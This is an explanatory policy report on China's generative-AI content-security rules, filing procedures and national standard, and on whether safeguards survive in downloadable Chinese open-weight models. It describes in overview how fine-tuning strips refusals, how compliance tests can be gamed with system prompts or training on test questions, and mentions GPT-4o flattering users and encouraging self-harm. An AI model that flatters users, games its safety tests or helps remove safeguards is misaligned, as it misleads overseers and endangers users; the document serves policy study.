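# Chinese content-security rules and the safeguards in Chinese open-weight AI models

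## Open-weight models, safeguards and tampering

China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to keep politically forbidden and other illegal content out of their systems' output. Several developers subject to these rules, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, also publish models as files that anyone can download, run and alter. A safeguard that works on the company's website may be missing from the downloaded file, or someone may remove it by altering the file. Whether a safeguard survives depends on where the developer placed it and how hard it is to undo.

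### Weights and what a downloader can do with them

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, software gives the model text, compares each prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. The developer saves the weights after a very large number of these adjustments. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), calls a model open-weight when its weights are free to download, use and modify. A fully open-source release would also include the training data and code, which few developers release.

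The weights of a hosted model stay on the company's servers, so the company can log or block requests, close accounts or replace the model overnight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of such models. It could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would go on working.

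People who download a model run it on private or rented machines, so the developer has no log of its use and no account to close. They can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples to shift the model towards the behaviour in them. Other methods delete some of the weights (pruning), combine two models into one (merging) or interfere with the model's internal signals while it runs. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, but they can inspect the examples that customers submit.

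The largest models need powerful hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the release post for its biggest model, recommends a cluster of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports a senior Zhipu engineer's argument that publishing the weights therefore changes little, because most people lack the computing power to deploy such models at a scale that would threaten China's national security. The argument is reasonable for mass deployment but weaker for misuse, since a person who wants help with a weapon or an intrusion needs only one running copy and can rent the hardware. It also doesn't apply to small models, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family starts at 0.6 billion parameters, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

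### Where a safeguard can sit

Training-data filtering removes material, such as papers on making a virus more dangerous, from the text collection before the main training run, so the model never learns it. The resulting gap in knowledge is part of the weights, so every copy of the model has it. Filtering is hard to do well. Casper and colleagues point out that cautious filters throw out many harmless documents, that developers may discover a mistake only at the end of a long and expensive run, and that offensive hacking and defensive security draw on closely intertwined knowledge. A user can also get around the gap by pasting a textbook chapter or scientific paper into the conversation, or by connecting the model to a web search.

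In refusal training, which follows the main training run, the developer trains the model on examples of polite refusals to forbidden requests until it is likely to refuse similar ones. The underlying knowledge stays in the weights. Chinese developers use this technique for two kinds of refusal. A political refusal is a refusal, an evasion or an official-line answer on a subject that is sensitive in China. A misuse refusal is a refusal to help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If the developer has trained either kind into the model, it is part of the released weights, and fine-tuning can change it.

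An external filter is software that runs alongside a hosted model. It checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks text that matches a list of terms or that a second, smaller model classifies as forbidden. The filter is not part of the published weights. A developer can release one as a separate download, as Alibaba does with Qwen3Guard, but users can choose not to install it. A company could therefore satisfy a content rule on its own website with an external filter alone, and publish the model's weights without it.

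### Tampering and the attacker's cost

Tampering means modifying published weights, by fine-tuning or other methods, in a way that stops safeguards from working. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a refusal; it leaves the weights unchanged and also works on hosted models. Tampering can be unintentional. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe as released. Deliberate removal is also common, and they count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

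Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives attempts to remove it. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so every model would fail a yes-or-no test. But a safeguard that a hobbyist can remove in an hour stops far fewer people than one that only a funded team with specialist data can remove. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance by the data, computing and skill that an attacker needs.

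Resistance to tampering is commonly measured in fine-tuning steps, each a round of adjusting the weights on a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues found that attackers undo the best refusal training and "unlearning" (attempts to erase knowledge after the main run) within dozens of steps. Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attacked those defences, the best held for only several hundred steps. Step counts can make a defence look stronger than it is, since even thousands of steps may take a few minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding or writing good training examples on a dangerous subject is a more interesting obstacle because money does not quickly remove it, but Casper and colleagues leave open how large that obstacle is.

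Once one person removes a model's refusals and uploads the altered copy, others only have to download it. The skill of the most capable volunteer therefore matters more than that of the typical user.

### Four choices open to a developer

A developer with a finished design and a safety concern can rely on refusal training alone. This is cheap and works well enough for ordinary users, but it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model's weights, where a few dozen fine-tuning steps can make it accessible again.

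Filtering training data makes tampering harder in a different way, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge rather than just remove a safeguard. Early experiments with biology are encouraging, while results in other areas are mixed. A developer has to filter the data before the main training run, because filtering it later means starting the run again.

Developers can also try to train a model to withstand later modification. In one family of methods, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples, as an attacker would, measures how quickly its safeguards fail, and adjusts the original so that the same attack makes slower progress. The developer repeats this cycle many times. Another family scrambles the model's internal representation of a hazardous subject. Casper and colleagues identify two persistent weaknesses in this research. Developers train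 against a narrow set of attacks, and a model that resists those may still be vulnerable to others. The methods that do hold up through repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, a clear drawback for a company competing on quality.

Withholding the weights keeps every other safeguard in force, since the external filter, the logs and the power to close accounts all depend on the model staying on the company's servers. A developer can also withhold them temporarily. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users of its own apps and API (the interface through which other programs call a model) on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July. A staged release lets a company watch how people use the model while it can still decide not to publish the weights. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps some of the strongest closed.

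### The four developers

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, works through problems step by step before answering and made Chinese open-weight models famous abroad. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026 and an updated version on 17 October, according to *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

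Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen family and has published more than 460 Qwen models in many sizes. It hopes developers who start with a free model will later buy its cloud services.

Moonshot AI is a start-up whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent. Its Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Open Source For You (2026) describes it as the largest open model in the world.

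Zhipu AI, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University and has taken money from Alibaba, Tencent and state bodies. Its models are called GLM, and the latest are GLM-5.3 and the lighter GLM-5.3 Flash. The company kept its 2024 flagship closed but switched to open releases after R1. Li Zixuan, a product director there, gave one reason in an interview that Cheung and Wang cite: American customers do not accept a Chinese company's API, so Zhipu has to be open to reach them.

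### How widely people use the models

Nobody has a full count of open-weight model use, because downloaded models don't send usage data to anyone. The available measures are downloads, modified copies and traffic through services that host many companies' models, and Chinese developers do well on all of them.

Chinese models had overtaken American ones in downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million by March 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of the open-model field. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads on its platform at 41% over the preceding year. Alibaba claims more than three billion downloads for Qwen. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported this as a six-month figure, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly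 half of S.Korean developers' new releases* gives it as a running total, so the comparison with Google and Meta may cover different periods. Automated systems also inflate download counts by fetching small models repeatedly. The median model downloaded in 2025 had only about 406 million parameters, far fewer than frontier models. Download counts also exclude private deployments and API use, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026).

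Altered copies are more relevant to tampering. According to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research (2026), 151,448 models were derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models, and 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, probably because it counts more loosely, since Hugging Face's own March figure rose from 113,000 to over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Developers in South Korea published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 and built 49.3% of them on Chinese models. A derivative can be harmless, such as a version for a particular language or a compressed copy for a phone, but the numbers show that altering Chinese weights is a common skill with plenty of ready-made tools. Licences seldom prevent it. Of 178 Chinese releases above 20 billion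 parameters in 2026, 59% used the Apache 2.0 licence and 22% the MIT licence, and both allow modification and redistribution.

Figures on hosted traffic usually come from OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to models from many companies. Chinese models received about 48% of its requests in the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, compared with 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). DeepSeek had 24.5%, Zhipu 13.4% and Qwen 5.4%. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and these requests go to hosted copies of the models, which may have filters around them.

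### Two questions

Chinese content-security rules govern what a service shows to the public in China. They would give lasting protection against the use of a modified copy abroad for cyberattacks or weapons work only under three conditions. Companies would have to comply by changing the model's weights and not only by filtering, the changes would have to cover help with dangerous tasks as well as political content, and they would have to be hard to undo. A company's own service could comply fully even if any of these conditions were not met.

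Casper and colleagues think private companies, in China and elsewhere, currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models. They read the documentation for the most popular model family from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations that released models in 2025. None of the ten mentions training a model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing its model against it. Alibaba's documentation for Qwen3 has one to three sentences on filtering training data for safety, while DeepSeek's for R1 and Zhipu's for GLM-4.5 have none. Casper and colleagues caution that companies may do more than they document.

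## Which Chinese rules bind a developer that publishes weights

Chinese law can lead developers to build safeguards into published weights only if it applies to the weights or to the company that uploads them. The main instrument is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. The Measures took effect on 15 August. Almost every duty in them falls on the "provider" of a "service", so a developer's obligations depend on what those two words cover.

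### What the Measures require of a provider

Article 2 applies the Measures to the use of generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the mainland public. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, pointed out when the final text appeared that the CAC's April 2023 draft had no such exemption. Baidu, SenseTime, Xiaomi and other companies had commented on the draft, and Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, think such comments led to several of the changes. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) write in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that the exemption greatly lightens the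 burden on companies while they are still developing a model.

Article 4 requires a provider to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or both false and harmful. The provider must also take steps against discrimination and respect other people's privacy, reputation and well-being. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are not on the list. A regulator could treat some help with either as endangering national security or other people's health, but most of the list concerns what the public reads and sees.

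Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online information content, so the company answers for the model's output much as an author would. Sun and Zeng find the scope of this responsibility unclear, because a user's prompt also shapes the answer. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. This article comes closest to requiring a change in the weights, but it concerns a service already in operation. A company can retrain the model behind its app without changing the copies it has already uploaded.

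Articles 7 and 8 require providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and take effective measures to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. The draft would have made them guarantee those qualities, which Sun and Zeng consider practically impossible with data from the open internet. Where people label data by hand, the provider must write clear labelling rules, train the labellers and spot-check their work. These duties also fall on "providers", even though the work is done long before launch. A laboratory that trained a model and never offered it to the mainland public would not have these duties under the Measures, although China's general laws on data and personal information would still apply.

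Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators apply this phrase to practically every chatbot or image generator open to the public, including those that customers reach through an API.

### How filing works

China has two procedures that companies call filing. Algorithm filing dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. A company enters details of its service and algorithm on a CAC website within ten working days of launch and attaches a self-assessment. Large-model filing, which companies usually complete second, developed after the Measures and is far more demanding. In the rest of this account, "filing" means large-model filing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes algorithm filing as largely a formality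 and large-model filing as repeated testing by the authorities. The study, published under the pseudonym Bit Wise, draws on official documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

The city of Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau sets out the newer procedure in 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies:

1. The company notifies the cyberspace office of its province and obtains the filing form.
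2. It prepares its documents according to the form and the assessment criteria.
3. It assesses the model itself, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is satisfied, it passes the case to the CAC in Beijing.
6. The CAC reviews the documents again, carries out its own technical review and issues a filing number, which it publishes.

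The documents include the security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the data-labelling rules, the list of blocked keywords and the company's test questions. The company also provides test accounts with and without its additional moderation, so officials can see how the model answers with less filtering. A developer that relied only on an external filter would risk failing this check, so it has a reason to train political refusals into the model. The national standard's pass marks also apply to the model's unprocessed output.

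A company that does not pass gets feedback, revises its documents or adjusts the model, and submits again. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail. Satisfying the regulator can take several rounds of fine-tuning, and some companies may keep resubmitting for a long time. Outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate because the CAC publishes only successful filings. The wait has become shorter, at least in Beijing, where officials said in February 2026 that filing took an average of two months after they introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

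A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model can use a lighter procedure called registration. According to the Guangzhou guide, it covers public services that directly call a filed model's capabilities, through an API or by other means. The applicant does not have to submit a security assessment report, and it receives an "online number" instead of a filing number. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that the authorities had accepted 796 filings and 481 registrations by 28 February 2026. Digital Policy Alert counted another 72 and 49 in March and April. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), from a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market, gives 598 registrations by the end of June.

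The formal penalties for breaking these rules are modest. The draft Measures provided for fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Article 21 of the final text refers instead to the penalties in other laws and, where those laws have none, allows warnings, orders to correct and finally suspension of the service. Losing distribution may do a developer more harm. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that in July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. The store cited the deep-synthesis rules, an earlier set of regulations on AI-generated media, and acted two weeks before the Measures took effect.

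### Is uploading weights a service?

The Chinese central government did not address published weights in the Measures, so any answer has to come from the definitions. Article 22 distinguishes "generative AI technology", meaning models and related technology that can generate content, from the "provider", meaning an organisation or individual that uses the technology to provide a service. On the plain reading, a file of weights is technology, since it generates nothing until someone runs it, and whoever runs it for the public is the provider. Article 2 supports this reading because it exempts model development until the developer offers a service to the mainland public.

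Article 22 is one of three pieces of text that could support the opposite reading. It includes services provided through programmable interfaces "and other means", and a regulator might interpret those words to cover a download. That would be a strained reading, because the definition still requires a service that generates content, and an uploader doesn't generate any.

The case for binding the developer is stronger under the deep-synthesis rules. They have applied since January 2023 to services that generate text, speech, images or virtual people, and they require both service providers and "technical supporters" to file their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion, according to 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. Baidu, for example, has filed as a service provider for its consumer chatbot and as a technical supporter for its products for business customers. If a Chinese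 company runs downloaded weights in a public chatbot, a regulator could call the developer its technical supporter. Even then, the developer would have to file an algorithm but would not have to submit the weights for approval before uploading them. A developer with its own Chinese app has probably filed already.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation [SAMR], 2025) is the English translation of the national standard on generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025. Its clause on models that run on the user's own device requires the service to be activated through official channels, to include a security module that checks output against keyword lists and keeps logs, and to fetch updates whenever the device is online. These requirements fit a phone assistant much better than a weights file, which has no such module and cannot fetch updates. If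 publishing weights counted as providing an on-device service, every ordinary open-weight release would breach the clause. Chinese companies have continued to publish weights since the standard took effect, which suggests that regulators do not read the clause that way.

The plain reading is therefore more likely, but it is inferred from definitions whose drafters had chatbots in mind. The Measures would not prevent the CAC from issuing an interpretation that treats some uploads as services.

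### One model, three users

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou finishes a chat model, puts it into its own app for Chinese users and uploads the weights to Hugging Face.

For the app, the developer is fully a provider. It must meet the content and training-data duties, go through filing, check what users type, handle complaints, and respond when illegal content appears. Under the national standard, it must also organise a new in-house assessment after any important update. Regulators can keep contacting the developer after launch, much as they do with social media platforms. All of this applies to the model running on the developer's servers and the filters around it.

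If a company in Shenzhen downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines for its employees only, Article 2 exempts it. If it opens a chatbot to the public, it becomes the provider and takes on the duties, including responsibility for whatever the model writes. It also has to supply its own filter, because the weights come without one. Whether it can register or must file is less clear. Registration is for services that "directly" use a filed model, and an unmodified copy may well qualify. A fine-tuned copy is harder to describe as direct use, so full filing looks like the safer assumption.

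For a time the Shenzhen company would also have needed the Hangzhou developer to file first. Clause 6(a) of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, required anyone building a service on a third party's foundation model to use one that its owner had filed with the authorities. So companies that wanted Chinese businesses to adopt their weights had a strong reason to file. The national standard that grew out of this document, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), drops the clause in both the Chinese original and the English translation. Its preface does not say that it replaces the 2024 document, so an official could in principle still cite the old clause, but the new standard is the text that now supports filing. The nearest remaining provisions are the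 duty in Article 7 to use foundation models from lawful sources and a recommendation that services disclose which foundation model they use.

In practice, filed models still get preference. The shorter registration route is open only to services built on them, and local governments tie subsidies to filing. A development zone in Beijing (北京经济技术开发区) refunds up to half the cost of a company's model contract, to a maximum of five million yuan. Its *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* requires the model service to be filed with the central CAC. This applies even to private deployment, where a customer runs the model on its own equipment and the Measures would often require nothing. A developer that wants to sell to such customers has a commercial reason to file, whatever the standard requires.

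Finally, a user in Germany downloads the same weights. The download involves no service to the public in mainland China. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China's First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* reads the Measures as exempting technologies aimed at users outside China. Neither the German user nor the Hangzhou developer acquires any duty under the Measures if the user fine-tunes the refusals away, publishes the result and opens a chatbot for other Europeans. This changes only if the chatbot is open to the public in China. Sun and Zeng read Article 2 as covering any service that people in China can reach, wherever its operator is. The authorities can then use technical measures under Article 20 to block the site, but they have no similar way to act on a copy stored on a computer in Germany.

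### Later changes

Since 2023 the CAC and its partner agencies have added rules for particular kinds of service, most recently for chatbots that imitate human companions. Like the Measures, these rules bind service providers. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law can change a provider's penalties without a change to the Measures, because Article 21 of the Measures takes its penalties first from that law and from the laws on data security, personal information and scientific progress. Higher fines would increase the risk for providers that break the rules, but they would not make uploading weights count as providing a service. The October 2026 draft of the export catalogue moves toward regulating models directly, since it would add AI models to the technologies China controls.

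### Does filing amount to review before release?

Scholars disagree about how strict filing is. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only have to register their security assessments with local offices and do not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators came to treat filing more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise compares the two views and concludes that regulators test products before launch and can keep them offline.

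The text of the final rules gives Zhang's view some support. The April 2023 draft explicitly required assessment and filing before launch, and Jia and Wang noticed that the final version dropped this wording. In practice, though, both still come before launch. The Guangzhou guide describes two levels of official review, with testing at the provincial level and no filing number for a model that falls short, and lawyers told Bit Wise that officials get access to the model before deployment. Sheehan's description therefore fits public chatbots in China better.

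Filing partly resembles a requirement that a government test every powerful model before anyone outside the company can use it. Officials examine the model without the company's added moderation, so they learn something about the model itself. A company whose Chinese business needs the CAC's approval also has good reason to avoid uploading anything that might annoy the regulator.

But the CAC can withhold only the filing number that a domestic public service needs, and a developer can upload weights to Hugging Face without one. Bit Wise thinks some companies may launch products overseas first while they wait for a filing result at home. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36Kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45% had completed the filing procedure. Research institutions had developed 60 of them and may never have planned a public service. The review also has a narrow purpose.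 Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected it to focus on content security, though nobody outside the government knows exactly what the testers ask. A regulator that checks mainly for forbidden political content could approve a model that gives competent help with a computer intrusion.

A developer that both files a model and publishes weights will find it easiest to upload the version that passed review. Users abroad then get that version's political refusals too, though no Chinese rule requires this. The Measures would also allow the developer to upload an earlier version, or one trained without those refusals.

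## The tests a model must pass under the national standard

A company that files a model must show officials that it has assessed the model's safety. The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which TC260 drafted, sets out what that assessment should contain. Its three chapters of requirements cover the training data, the model, and the service around the model, which includes screening users' requests and handling complaints. Only the data and model chapters can affect the weights that people download.

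### Legal weight and drafters

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. But Bit Wise, in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer based on the May 2024 draft, thinks it may become binding in practice. That seems likely, because the standard's introduction ties it to filing, testing and evaluation, and companies seeking a filing number must satisfy officials who use it as their reference.

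The national standard's predecessor, a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024, set out a reporting procedure. A company had to mark every provision on data, models, service measures and test materials as met, not met or not applicable, and attach evidence. Three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, had to sign a report prepared in-house. A company that did not meet a provision could describe another measure and prove that it worked equally well. The national standard drops this procedure and instead specifies which records assessors should inspect for each requirement, how many they should sample and which results count as compliant.

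The standard's main text requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be acceptable. The sizes of the question banks and the required refusal rates carry less weight because they appear only in Appendix B, which the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), labels as informative. The 2024 document had put the refusal rates in its main text. The output clause in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) had no pass mark, and the final version added the 90% rule.

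Bit Wise reports that, according to NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, provincial offices often want higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of the minimum 2,000, and to reach a refusal rate of 97% instead of 95%. The company gains from making compliance sound difficult, but one of its subsidiaries helped draft the standard and probably knows how officials apply it. In its introduction to the English translation of TC260's standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) questions whether the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

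DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are among the organisations that drafted the national standard, alongside Baidu, Huawei Cloud, several universities, the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Zhipu helped to draft the 2024 document but is not listed as a drafter of the national standard, and Moonshot is not listed for either. The lists do not identify who proposed which clause, but two of the four developers helped to write the tests their models must pass, so any gap between those models and the standard is unlikely to come from misunderstanding it.

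### Rules for training data

Before collecting training data from a source, which can be a website domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, a company must take a random sample and estimate how much of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information". If the share exceeds 5%, the company may not collect from that source. After collecting, it must sample the data again, and it may not train on data from any source above 5%. The standard defines illegal and unhealthy information as content that carries any of 29 of its 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to infringing copyright.

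A source can pass with one bad item in twenty, so a separate clause requires the company to filter all its training data before use, with keyword lists, classifiers (smaller models that sort text into categories), manual checks or other methods. Appendix B then sets tests for the filtered data. Human checkers examine at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and must find at least 96% of them clean. Software examines at least a tenth of the whole collection, and at least 98% must pass. Some bad items can therefore remain after filtering. With the minimum manual sample, the company can have 160 bad items and still pass, and a collection of a billion documents could pass the software check with about 20 million that the company's own tools would flag.

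Other rules concern where the data comes from. A company needs several sources for each language and each type of data, and must mix foreign and Chinese material in a "reasonable" proportion, which the standard does not define. It must keep licences, contracts or collection records, and it may not collect pages whose owners forbid crawling. The 2024 document also banned any information blocked under China's cybersecurity laws. The national standard does not, so a foreign site blocked in China is not excluded for that reason alone.

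A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), repeats the 5% limit and the two pass marks. It also requires every source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. If each website counted as a source, a company could use at most 100 websites per language. No large collection of web text could meet that limit, so companies presumably count a whole ready-made dataset as one source. Alibaba Cloud helped draft this standard too.

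The companion standard is stricter about fine-tuning data, which must contain no known risky content after filtering. It also requires companies to reduce the chance that someone can induce a model to produce risky content, for example by thoroughly filtering out samples that contain it. This requirement comes closest of any in the two standards to a lasting safeguard, but the filtering covers the same 29 risks. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, a translation of the draft, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes protecting people from physical harm and preventing disinformation, as well as censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. A scientific paper on how a virus spreads is neither illegal nor unhealthy in this sense, so the standard gives companies no reason to remove it.

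Enforcement depends heavily on what companies choose to record. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and protecting intellectual property are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing said companies may hide their use of forbidden data. Alibaba asked for looser rules in an April 2024 article, proposing fewer controls on training data and more on output, apart from a few red lines such as national security.

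### Rules for training the model

While training a model, a company must treat the safety of its output as one of the main measures of quality. The standard gives two examples of how to do this, both of which are refusal training or close to it. The company can build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model, and test the model again after each update. It can also fine-tune the model on data that people have labelled for safety. A company could choose another method, but assessors will look in its technical plans and training records for measures of this kind.

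The labelling rules separate "functional" examples, which teach a model to do tasks, from "safety" examples, which teach it what to avoid. For functional examples, the company checks a sample from every batch and discards the whole batch if it finds illegal or unhealthy content. Someone other than the labeller must approve every safety example. According to Bit Wise, a draft of a separate labelling standard would have required safety examples to make up at least 30% of all labelled data. That would be a large share for refusals and approved answers, although the final figure may differ.

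The company must also check the model regularly for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and remove any it finds by fine-tuning or "unlearning". This protects the company and its users from an attacker who tampered with the model before release, but not from people who alter it afterwards.

### Why the output test applies to the weights

The main text requires that at least 90% of "model-generated content" be free of the 31 risks. A note in the chapter on models defines this phrase as original content that the model outputs directly, without other processing. A company therefore cannot reach 90% by using an external filter to delete the model's bad answers. The model itself has to produce acceptable text, so the safeguards are normally in its weights.

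The 2024 document listed the rule that a provider must refuse obviously extreme questions among the measures for serving users, next to keyword screening and account suspension. The May 2024 draft also moved this rule under model output, where it remains in the final standard. A company could read the old placement as allowing a filter in front of the model to do the refusing, but that reading is harder to defend now.

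Even if a model passes the test, the service provider must still use external filters to screen what users type, suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden content, and employ enough staff to monitor the output. The 2024 document set the suspension limit at three consecutive violations or five in a day, while the national standard lets the provider choose the number.

The definition of unprocessed output covers what happens after the model has written its answer, but it does not mention system prompts. These are instructions that the company places ahead of the user's question, and they can steer a model towards refusals without changing its weights. A company could test its model with a strict system prompt and argue that the output was still unprocessed. A user who downloaded the weights could then run the model without the prompt and get worse behaviour than the test recorded.

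### Question banks and pass marks

The company prepares three sets of questions. The largest, for testing generated content, must have at least 2,000 questions and cover all 31 risks. Another has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should not refuse. Each set must cover every language and type of content that the service offers. The company must update all three at least once a month, which lets it follow changes in what the authorities consider sensitive. It also uses a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, to filter data and answers.

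| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in the smallest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content, manual check | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers free of the 31 risks | 100 risky answers |
| Generated content, software check | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers free of the 31 risks | 100 risky answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 questions answered |
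| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 questions refused |

The 90% rule applies to the total, with no separate pass mark for any single risk. Suppose a company builds a bank of 2,000 questions. It needs at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14, which makes 1,130 questions and leaves 870 to distribute as it likes. If the company includes only the minimum of 50 questions on each of three political risks, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 on each of the three. A model that gave a forbidden answer to all 75 of those questions, and to 20 others, would have 95 failures and pass with 90.5%.

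Other risks have little effect on the score. The bank needs only 20 questions on the listed risk of endangering someone's physical or mental health, so about ten will appear in the sample. A model that failed all ten would lose one percentage point.

A refusal normally contains none of the 31 risks, so a model could do well on the large test by refusing nearly everything. The standard prevents this with a set of questions that the model should not refuse, which cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model that declined to discuss Chinese history at all would risk failing. The model therefore has to discuss many sensitive subjects without saying anything forbidden, which gives the company a reason to teach it the official line as well as refusals.

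The rule against unnecessary refusals could also discourage refusals meant to prevent misuse. The main text requires the model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal and unhealthy content, and to answer all others. A cautious developer might want its model to decline detailed questions about growing a dangerous microbe, even when the person asking seems to be a student. Read literally, the standard does not support that refusal and may even forbid it. The test does not reward a company for such caution, though officials are unlikely to object to it, and the minimum set of questions includes none on laboratory science or computer security that would reveal it.

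The company writes the questions, runs the tests and judges the answers. It may hire an outside assessor, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody does. The standard does not require the company to keep its test questions out of its training data, and a model trained on them can score well without behaving well on new questions. The provincial office's own tests during filing are the main check on this problem.

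### The 31 risks

Appendix A sorts the risks into five groups.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values (8) | Inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system; endangering national security and interests or harming the national image; inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence, obscenity or pornography; spreading false and harmful information; other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit | 50 |
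| Discrimination (9) | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination | 50 |
| Commercial violations (5) | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; using algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition; other commercial violations | 20 |
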